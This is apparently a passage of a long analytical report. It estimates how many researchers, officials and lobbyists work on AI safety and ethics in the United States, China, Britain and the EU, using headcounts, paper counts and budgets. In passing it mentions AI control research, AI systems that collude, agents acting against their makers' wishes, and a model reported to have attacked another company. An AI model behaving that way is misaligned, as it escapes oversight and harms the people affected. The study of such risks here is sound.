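| Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence | Non-technical | 12 |
| Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University | Technical | 10 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Non-technical | 10 |
| Concordia AI | Non-technical | 8 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Non-technical | 5 |

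That is 4% of the total, and only slightly more people than he counts at Anthropic alone. More than half of the technical FTEs work for organisations headquartered in the United States. Under 2% work for Chinese organisations, all of them in one university group. Taken literally, the list implies that no Chinese AI company employs anyone to work on safety.

China may well have far fewer safety researchers than the United States, but these figures also depend on what someone can find by searching in English. Chinese university groups often describe their members on Chinese-language pages. LinkedIn, one of McAleese's main sources, closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a reader may not be able to tell from its name whether a laboratory studies AI that escapes human control or ordinary computer security. The researcher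 from the Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that many Chinese groups were missing, including one in Beijing with "AI safety" in its web address.

A difference in visibility can distort the comparison badly. Suppose McAleese found 80% of safety workers outside China but only 20% of those in China. The true numbers would be

outside China: 1,048 ÷ 0.8 = 1,310

in China: 45 ÷ 0.2 = 225

China's share would then be 15% instead of 4%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Olson's figures don't help, because she asked only about American and British laboratories.

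Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tracks Chinese research groups in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, largely through the papers they publish. This method should find many groups that an English-language search for safety organisations would miss. Estimating the number of people, however, requires a further guess about how many in each group work on safety. Thirty groups would amount to 90 FTEs if each had three people working full time on safety, and to 300 if each had ten. A figure comparable with McAleese's would require checking the groups' Chinese web pages and asking their leaders how much of each member's time goes to safety.

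### Estimating the people nobody has listed

Comparing two lists of people who work in the same field can sometimes show how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one list of safety researchers has *n*₁ names, another has *n*₂, and *m* names are on both. If the second list is like a random draw from the whole field of *N* people, the share of its names that are also on the first list should equal the first list's share of the field:

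*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*, and so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

For example, if an invented list of 600 people and another of 500 have 300 names in common, then

*N* = 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000

The two lists contain 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people, so about 200 are on neither.

The method requires names. Hilton's three sources overlap, but he averaged their totals without comparing who was in them, so his estimate can't correct for people all three missed.

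It also requires that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. This assumption would almost certainly fail for AI safety, because everyone who compiles such lists finds the same well-known groups first. Suppose the field has 1,600 people, half of them well known and half obscure. Each list includes 75% of the well-known people and 5% of the obscure ones.

| Group | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
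|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 800 | 600 | 450 | 800 |
| Obscure | 800 | 40 | 2 | 800 |
| Everyone together | 1,600 | 640 | 452 | 906 |

For everyone together, the formula gives 640 × 640 ÷ 452 ≈ 906, about 700 too low. Both lists are full of famous people, so they overlap heavily and look almost complete. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for obscure researchers depends on just two people who appear on both lists. With three such people, that estimate would fall to 533, and with one it would rise to 1,600.

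If Chinese researchers are mostly in the obscure group, estimating the world total from two English-language lists would leave most of them out. It would be better to compile two separate lists within China, perhaps one from Chinese conference programmes and one from research grants, and compare those.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) could serve as a second list of the whole technical field. It organises the field by research agenda and gives names and an FTE estimate for each. But McAleese helped write the previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), so the two lists are unlikely to be independent. The people named also aren't all full-time workers. Under one approach to interpretability, for example, it names Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom can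 be spending much of his week on it. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, which is enough to give newcomers an overview of the field but not to establish how people divide their time.

### The uncounted ethics workforce

AI ethics has no equivalent of McAleese's list and no census for the United States, China or the world, so even a rough total would be a guess.

McAleese's safety total includes some people who work on ethics. He counts 15 FTEs each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre, which together make up 11% of his non-technical total. All three do a good deal of work on the social effects of AI systems already in use. Hilton excluded such work unless it directly reduced existential risk. Adding an ethics total to McAleese's safety total would therefore count some people twice, while adding it to Hilton's mostly would not.

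Companies usually call AI ethics work "responsible AI" and spread it across many jobs. Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. That is at least 120 or so full-time equivalents, and the other 230 or so people spent an unknown share of their time on it. The figure is over three years old, and Microsoft's definition includes some safety work. Still, the count at this one company was close to McAleese's 2022 estimate for the whole safety field, so the ethics workforce could easily be larger than the safety workforce.

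Academics are harder to count because ethics research takes place in law, philosophy, sociology and medicine as well as computer science. A law professor who writes books on policing may also publish one article about facial recognition. Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers, which is split almost evenly between ethics and safety, would miss most work of that kind. People in civil society are also hard to count. A trade union official who negotiates over software that monitors warehouse workers is doing AI ethics by most definitions, but she probably wouldn't describe her job that way.

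In China, too, a headcount could greatly overstate the amount of work being done. Since December 2023, national rules have required universities, companies and other bodies to set up ethics review committees of at least seven members if their research in fields such as AI touches on sensitive ethical questions. If 1,000 of these committees reviewed AI projects, they would have at least 7,000 members. But if those 7,000 people each spent one of about 21 working days a month on AI, their work would amount to about 333 full-time equivalents.

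## How much published AI research is about safety, by country

Between 2019 and 2024, about 4.5% of English-language AI papers from American organisations were about safety, compared with about 1.5% of those from Chinese organisations. These percentages come from counts by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that tracks research on new technologies. ETO counted 11,829 safety papers out of 261,681 American AI papers, and 6,772 out of 459,932 Chinese ones.

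A paper counts as American if at least one author works at an organisation in the United States, whatever that author's nationality. ETO counts a paper with authors in both the United States and China once for each country.

### How a model picks out safety papers

ETO treats a paper as AI safety research if it is mainly about making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. That covers robustness to strange or malicious inputs, explainability, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, and unwanted bias. Bias is usually an ethics topic, so the total includes some ethics research as well as safety research. A paper on removing racial bias from credit-scoring software would count, but a philosophical paper on what makes a lending decision fair would not. The definition also leaves out most privacy research and much public policy research.

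The papers come from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, far too many for people to sort by hand. ETO's *Documentation* explains how its staff trained a model to do it:

1. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. For 256 of the articles, other researchers independently did the same, and the two verdicts agreed 75% of the time.
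2. They wrote 83 rough rules, most of them searches for particular words, and used the rules to label these articles and 15,000 more.
3. They trained a statistical model on the rough labels and ran it on the AI articles with an English title or abstract.

In a test, the model flagged 80% of the papers that staff had marked as safety research, and staff had marked 73% of the papers it flagged. The model is probably less accurate on the whole database, because some of the test papers came from conferences and workshops related to safety, where safety papers are common. Where safety papers are rare, a larger share of the papers the model flags are wrongly flagged.

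ETO's parent body has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that campaigns for AI safety, according to Semafor. But if ETO had wanted safety to look neglected, it would have chosen a narrow definition of safety research, and its definition is so broad that it raises the count.

### Why the American share fell by half

In 2024, Semafor was the first to report that 5% of 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. ETO then published *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017–2022, and updated the figures in 2025 in *Still a drop in the bucket*. Both put safety at about 2% of all AI research. The current figures are in an online Research Almanac.

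| Edition | Years | Safety papers | With US authors | With Chinese authors | Highly cited, US | Highly cited, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| Current | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

"Highly cited" means in the top 10% of that year's safety papers by citations. The current total of 56,000 (11,829 ÷ 0.21) is about 3% of all AI papers.

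Some of the fall in the American share must come from changes to the database. Between the 2025 edition and the current one, the six-year window lost 2018 and gained 2024, when American organisations almost certainly published more on safety than in 2018. The number of American papers should therefore have risen, but it fell from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829. ETO must have removed papers it used to credit to the United States, or stopped crediting them to the country. In August 2025, ETO changed both its data sources and the model that matches authors to organisations, and either change could have had this effect.

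The database has also lost many Chinese journals, but that can't be the reason. Removing Chinese papers would make the American share larger.

The United States has really lost ground to China, though. The current Almanac applies one method to all six years, and in it the yearly number of American safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the Chinese number grew by 365%. Spread over five years, the growth rates are

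United States: 1.66^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 11% a year

China: 4.65^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 36% a year

The number of American safety papers for every Chinese one therefore fell by 1 − (1.66 ÷ 4.65), or 64%. If growth was steady, the figures for the first and last years were roughly these:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American safety papers | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| Chinese safety papers | 460 | 2,130 |
| Safety as a share of American AI papers | 4.0% | 5.0% |
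| Safety as a share of Chinese AI papers | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The numbers of papers for 2024 are probably too low for both countries, since ETO warns that its latest two years may be incomplete.

China's output of safety papers grew quickly, but its share of the world total stayed at 12%. Other countries' output also grew, with India's up by 1,481%. The world total also includes papers that don't list where their authors work. If these papers have become more common, they have lowered every country's measured share, and China's actual share may have risen.

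### How far each country specialises in safety

The specialisation index is a country's share of the world's safety papers divided by its share of all AI papers. Both shares have to cover the same years. The shares of all AI papers come from ETO's *The state of global AI research* for 2017–2022 and from the Almanac for 2019–2024. The 2025 edition didn't give these shares, so the table omits that edition.

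| Years | Papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | All | 40 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.2 | 12 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.5 |
| 2019–2024 | All | 21 ÷ 14 = 1.5 | 12 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.5 |
| 2017–2022 | Highly cited | 58 ÷ 36 ≈ 1.6 | 20 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.6 |
| 2019–2024 | Highly cited | 30 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.3 | 16 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.5 |

China publishes about half as much safety research as expected from its total AI research output, and the United States about one and a half times as much. The fall in the American index from 2.2 to 1.5 is as doubtful as the fall in the American share, because both depend on the same revised data.

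Mixing sources would distort the index. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025. Hung splits the credit for each paper among its authors' countries, so a paper with five American authors and one Chinese author adds a sixth of a paper to China's count instead of a whole one. ETO's 12% covers a different period and uses a different counting method, so dividing it by Hung's 36% would lower the Chinese index to 0.33 without comparing like with like.

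The classifier's mistakes probably make safety's share of AI research look more similar in the two countries than it is. If 27% of the 56,000 flagged papers were wrongly flagged, and these were spread evenly across AI research, China, with a quarter of all AI papers, would have about 3,800 of them and the United States about 2,100. Without them, safety would make up 3.7% of American AI papers and 0.6% of Chinese ones, a ratio of about six to one instead of three to one. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because wrongly flagged papers will cluster in topics close to safety.

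China has strong groups despite its low index. In the ETO data, Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited safety papers, more than any other organisation, and Carnegie Mellon University is next with 126. Tencent has 162 safety papers in total, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76, but McAleese's list of people working on safety included nobody at a Chinese company. The broad definition accounts for some of these papers, but it is unlikely to account for all of them.

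China's share is also small in research on bias, one of the main subjects of AI ethics. Of the 692 papers on bias in AI that Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues collected for *Whose fairness?* (2026), 389 (56%) had American authors and 60 (9%) had Chinese authors. The Chinese share was 19.1% for work on language models but 1.5% for general methods of measuring and reducing bias. The collection probably overstates the American lead, because it includes papers from a conference on fairness and takes the rest from databases such as Scopus that favour English-language work.

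### What English-only data miss in China

Chinese policies have made it hard for foreign researchers to get data on Chinese-language publications. ETO therefore restricts the Almanac to papers with an English title or abstract and advises readers to be particularly careful with its figures for China.

The restriction also affects Our World in Data's charts of AI papers, which republish figures from ETO's parent body. In October 2025, the site's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the figures as covering English- and Chinese-language work. By April 2026, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) said that they cover only papers with an English title or abstract. A reader who compares China's numbers in the two versions could mistake a change in coverage for a change in research.

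Papers in Chinese could close the gap in the number of safety papers. China would need about 5,060 more to match the American count. About 343,000 AI papers in Chinese would include that many if they dealt with safety as often as China's English-language papers do. That total is plausible, since Chinese organisations published 460,000 AI papers in English over the same six years.

Papers in Chinese are much less likely to explain the gap in specialisation. If Chinese organisations also published 460,000 AI papers in Chinese, safety would have to make up 7.6% of those, about five times the rate in English, for its overall share to match the 4.5% in the United States. This seems unlikely for technical work, since ambitious researchers have strong reasons to send it to the big international conferences. Articles on ethics and law meant for Chinese officials are more likely to appear only in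 Chinese, but the Almanac's definition would exclude many of them in any language.

The definition of safety affects the count more than the language does. Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, counts only technical papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced systems. Its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. If the steady-growth estimate above is right, roughly 150 Chinese papers a month met the Almanac's broad definition at that time. So perhaps one in ten Chinese papers on safety in the broad sense deals with the dangers of the most advanced AI.

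### Safety papers at the three biggest conferences

Safety research has grown much faster at the leading machine-learning conferences than in AI research as a whole. In 2026, a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

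| Year | Share about safety | Papers about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS takes place late in the year. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS should not change the 8.3% much.

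Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, 457 about training models to behave as intended, 298 about resistance to adversarial inputs and 286 about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Only nine were about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the safety field publishes, so more people may work on control than this number suggests.

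Part of the growth could also come from changes in how researchers describe their work. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a researcher who switched from the word "robustness" to "safety" could have their papers classified differently without changing subject. But that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold increase in the share.

Most of these papers come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The team checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve did (16%). The team thinks its search missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the figure to 17% or 18%. A headcount of safety organisations, such as the estimate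 of 1,100 full-time equivalents, will therefore miss most of the people who write safety papers. The true number of full-time equivalents is not necessarily six times higher, since many of these people may write one safety paper and go back to other work.

The figures of 2% and 8.3% can both be right because they cover different years and publications and are based on different definitions of safety. Adding up several years of conference papers makes this easier to see.

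| Papers covered | Definition of safety | Years | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI papers | Broad | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| English-language AI papers | Broad | 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Three conferences | Narrow | 2019–2023 | 0.9% |
| Three conferences | Narrow | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Three conferences | Narrow | 2020–2025 | 3.2% |
| Three conferences | Narrow | 2026 | 8.3% |

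For 2019–2024, the conference share is lower than the Almanac's because the conference count classifies fairness and explainability separately from safety. The 8.3% figure is high mainly because it covers only 2026, after three years of very rapid growth. The three-conference share for 2020–2025, 3.2%, is close to what Roytburg and Miller found with a keyword method. They classed 2.8% of papers from twelve conferences in those years as purely about safety, or 3.4% with mixed papers included.

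Even a much higher share of safety papers at these conferences would barely change the worldwide figure. The conferences accepted 8,905 papers in 2024, while researchers worldwide publish around 300,000 AI papers a year in English, most of them in less prominent venues.

The conference classification ranks organisations, not countries. Stanford's AI Index gives figures by country, but for a broader category called responsible AI. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, the Index counted 788 American and 322 Chinese papers at selected conferences in 2024, and 394 American and 812 Chinese ones in 2025. China may well have overtaken the United States, since the growth rates in the Almanac would also have put it ahead in about 2025. But a change in the list of conferences or in the data on authors' employers is a more likely explanation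 for the American drop than a real halving of output, because the number of safety papers at the three biggest conferences doubled that year.

### How separate the safety and ethics researchers are

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with people from their own field, but the divide is probably less sharp than the best-known figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller looked at the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection and found that 83.1% of the pairs who had written a paper together were from the same field. The two fields are of similar size, so pairing people at random would give about 50%.

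Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be quite right. Someone who has written only about safety can't share a paper with someone who has written only about ethics, because the paper would count towards both of their records. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve people who have written about both, who make up about half of the total and whom the calculation assigned to one side.

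The method also produces some agreement automatically, because a joint paper pushes both of its authors towards the same side. Imagine that two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and that everyone picks topics by tossing a coin. Each person ends up on the same side as the joint paper unless both of their other papers went the other way, so the chance is 3/4. The chance that both end up on the same side as each other is then

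(3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 62.5%

although neither cares whether a co-author works on safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling cuts the connection between people's labels and their joint papers, so it can't correct for this effect. A fairer test would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. The share would probably still be well above half, but lower than 83.1%.

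They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passes through the best-connected 1% of authors in 58.0% of cases. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence is unrelated to the two fields and would appear in any network with a few very prolific authors.

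The comparison of how many people can reach each other through co-authors is more convincing, and it shows a real but moderate separation between safety and ethics researchers. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

A co-authorship network doesn't show whether researchers read and borrow from each other's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review, the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, and individual researchers.

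The two researchers found that several subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers and people who have no way to appeal an automated decision, while safety papers cover AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other. Papers in both fields cover explaining what models do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. One of the researchers assigned all the papers to categories, so another reader might have found more or less overlap.

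Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a program turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the two fields were in each year. The fields have moved closer together over time, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that this may be because researchers now use the same AI tools to polish their prose. Researchers in both fields also write more and more about large language models, which would make their abstracts look alike even if they were studying different questions.

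Neither study compares countries. The only Chinese groups among the 35 sources of safety papers were at Tsinghua University, so the divide that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe is mostly among researchers in North America and Europe.

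## How many officials and legislators work on AI safety

There is no known census of the officials and legislators who work on AI safety in the United States, China or elsewhere. The best figures cover the staff of a few specialised government bodies. Britain has over 100 technical staff, the European Union has over 40 people in its AI safety unit, and the United States probably has 30 to 40.

These figures leave out many of the people who make the decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first US government discussions about the model, including the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the White House staff secretary. A count of people who work mainly on AI safety would miss nearly all of them. Widening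 it to everyone who ever deals with the subject would bring in much of the cabinet.

### The American centre

The main American body is a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models from companies that take part voluntarily. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the available figures date from its time as CAISI.

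Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for the centre, estimates CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, to be spent over two years.

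The number of staff is harder to find. Transformer reported in July that CAISI's British counterpart had more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding. The funding ratio is correct, though a reader might suspect Transformer of exaggerating how neglected CAISI is because its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The British body gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the American budget as about one-eighth of the British one because it leaves out the loan.

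The budget also allows a rough check on the staff ratio. The Institute for Progress assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It adds 10% for other overheads, then another 18% for outside contracts and computing. Therefore

budget = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ staff × $454,000

At that price, $15 million pays for 33 people. The table applies the same sum to the other amounts under discussion in Washington.

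| Annual funding | Source of the figure | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to give CAISI a basis in law | 44 |
| $27 million | Trump administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, for all the tasks the government has given CAISI | 185 |
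| $100 million | Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill | 220 |

The estimate of 33 could easily be wrong by ten either way. The Institute for Progress assumes everyone earns a salary near the top of the civil service scale, which makes its estimate too low. Other agencies can also lend CAISI people who don't appear in its budget. But ABC News reports that people have left, and if positions are vacant, CAISI has fewer staff than its budget could pay for.

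CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has run both since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the centre has about 33 people, that is almost a tenth of its staff, and its headcount would depend on whether those three are included.

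### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after companies release them. It had grown to over 100 technical staff by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science and technology department it belongs to. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a May New York Times article, reports roughly 100 employees in total.

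These two figures are slightly inconsistent, because the AI Security Institute's website lists policy, operations and strategy teams in addition to the technical staff. The Institute for Progress says comparable organisations have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support workers, for a total of 110 to 117, which a journalist might well round to 100. That total would also put CAISI below 40 people if Transformer's ratio is correct, in line with the estimate from its budget.

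Higher pay is probably not the reason Britain has more testers. AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The Institute for Progress used almost the same salary for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector. AISI faces the same problem but has hired three times as many testers.

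Britain's October 2026 budget included another £120 million for AISI, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported beforehand. If spread over four years, this would raise AISI's annual funding by 45%. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act on their own against their makers' wishes. The unit's staff will be working on AI safety, but they won't be included in AISI's headcount.

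The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in that unit have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people. About half of the staff therefore work in other parts of the office, whose duties also include promoting research and innovation.

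Announced staff numbers can exceed actual ones. In May 2024, the European Commission said its AI Office would have more than 140 employees when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later found just over 125. The Commission now expects to add about 40 posts to the safety and regulation units during 2027, which would increase their combined staff by more than half. The jobs are not very secure. A July call for applicants by the European Commission (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable to a maximum of six years.

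The technical staff in Britain, the EU safety unit and the estimate for CAISI add up to about 175 people. McAleese's 2025 list had about 135 at government bodies in the same three places. The difference could be due to growth, or he could have missed some people.

The three bodies also do different work. The AI Office can fine companies, so it needs lawyers and investigators. AISI and CAISI can only test models and report what they find. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff may explain this, but CAISI may also have found problems that nobody outside the government knows about, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

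### Members of Congress and their advisers

The number of members of Congress who work on AI safety depends on what counts as working on it. Bill sponsorship is the easiest measure to check, but it leaves out members who only vote. For example, the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI, a government body for testing AI. Some of the members who voted for it may care less about catastrophe than about American technical standards or testing Chinese models, which are also part of CAISI's work.

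In 2024, the US House had an AI task force of 24 members, about 6% of the chamber, with half from each party. Its subjects ranged from farming to copyright, so its size doesn't show how many members worked on safety. Few members have technical training, though Representative Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI.

Searching speeches for words such as "extinction" or "loss of control" would find members who talk about the gravest risks, but also some who mention them only to dismiss them. At the July hearing, Obernolte cited a "loss of control at OpenAI", whose model had just attacked another company, as a reason to strengthen CAISI. The search would count him, but it wouldn't show whether he expects anything worse to happen.

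Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members now get some of their technical advice from fellows funded from outside Congress. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts on AI and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Adding up the programmes' published lists would give the number of fellows but not how many work on AI safety, because a technologist in a senator's office may spend the year on privacy or broadband.

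In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows in offices that were helping to write AI policy. Critics objected that a single donor with ties to leading AI companies was gaining influence over the rules for those companies, and that its fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes. Supporters reply that fellows answer to their host offices, not to the donor, and that Congress would otherwise lack the expertise. In December 2023, Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were also supporting six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Congress.

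Kratsios's trouble with recruitment supports the argument about expertise, but it doesn't answer the complaint about influence. If the programme tends to attract people who already share a donor's priorities, a fellow can bring those priorities into an office without being told to. Comparing the bills of offices with and without a fellow wouldn't show whether this happens, because an office that asks for an AI expert was probably already interested in AI. A fairer comparison would be between offices that asked for a fellow and got one and offices that asked but didn't get one.

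### Counting lobbyists

Washington has far more AI lobbyists than AI safety officials, but the usual count exaggerates the difference. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of corporate lobbying, found that more than 3,400 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up 120% from the year before. That is about a hundred times the estimated staff of CAISI.

Counts like this come from the reports that US law requires lobbyists to file every quarter. The reports name the lobbyists for each client, describe the subjects they lobbied on, and give the client's total spending. An analyst searches the descriptions for AI and counts the names. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a meeting about hospital funding therefore counts as much as one who worked only on AI. If the average lobbyist in the 2023 count spent 5% of their time on AI, the 3,400 would be equivalent to 170 people working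 on it full time.

The reports also don't divide a client's spending by subject, so the total for all clients that mention AI includes a lot of money for lobbying on tax and trade. The number of lobbyists doesn't show which policies they support, since groups that favour strict safety rules have to register too. A person who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register as that client's lobbyist, so a former official who mostly gives companies strategic advice may not be counted.

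### Why China has no comparable number

In China, several large institutions share responsibility for AI safety, and none of them exists mainly for that purpose.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces rules for chatbots and other AI services. It also polices the rest of the Chinese internet, so its total staff would be far too large a number.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry along with telecommunications and much of manufacturing.
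- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a framework for AI safety in 2024. Its members come from companies, universities and government bodies, and most have full-time jobs there.
- State research academies, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, test AI models and help to draft standards, among many other kinds of work.

Counting TC260's members would overstate how many people work on AI safety, just as counting the members of China's ethics review committees would overstate how many work on AI ethics.

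The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in international discussions among AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions, so McAleese's guess of 10 full-time equivalents can't be compared with the staff of AISI. Suppose a network of ten institutes has a secretariat of 5 people, and each institute employs 500 people, of whom 10 work on AI safety. The network could then report 5, 100 or 5,000 staff. The 100 is closest to what AISI's figure measures, but finding it would require asking every institute how its people spend their time.

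The same method would also raise the American number. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have their own experts. Counting every Chinese institute that works on AI safety but only one American centre would make China look better staffed than it is, while counting only the Chinese association's own people would make it look worse staffed.

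### Surveys of policymakers

Officials' opinions about AI are harder to study than the public's, because there are few officials and they have reasons to be careful about what they say. Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Most supported federal regulation of AI, and support among Republicans grew between the two surveys. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But city and county officials deal mostly with local services, so their answers are weak evidence of what federal policymakers think.

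A survey of Congress would be imprecise because Congress has only 535 voting members. If 15% of them replied, there would be about 80 answers, with a margin of error of about 10 points even without any bias in who replied. Assistants would also fill in the form for some members. Chinese officials have a stronger reason than ordinary citizens to repeat the government's position, so a direct survey of them would reveal little about their private views.

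### The available counts

| Body or group | Country | Number | Date | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | United States | About 33 | Fiscal 2026 | Estimate of the staff that $15 million would pay for |
| AI Security Institute | Britain | Over 100 | March 2026 | Technical staff only |
| AI Security Institute | Britain | Roughly 100 | May 2026 | All employees, according to The Star |
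| AI Office | European Union | Over 140 | 2026 | All staff, including those who promote research and innovation |
| AI Office, safety and regulation units | European Union | 71 | 2026 | All staff of the two units |
| AI Office, safety unit | European Union | Over 40 | 2026 | All staff, most with technical backgrounds |
| House task force on AI | United States | 24 | 2024 | Members of Congress, on all AI subjects |
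| AI lobbyists | United States | Over 3,400 | 2023 | Everyone who reported lobbying on AI, however briefly |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | China | 10 | 2025 | McAleese's guess at full-time equivalents |

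## How public concern reaches law in the United States

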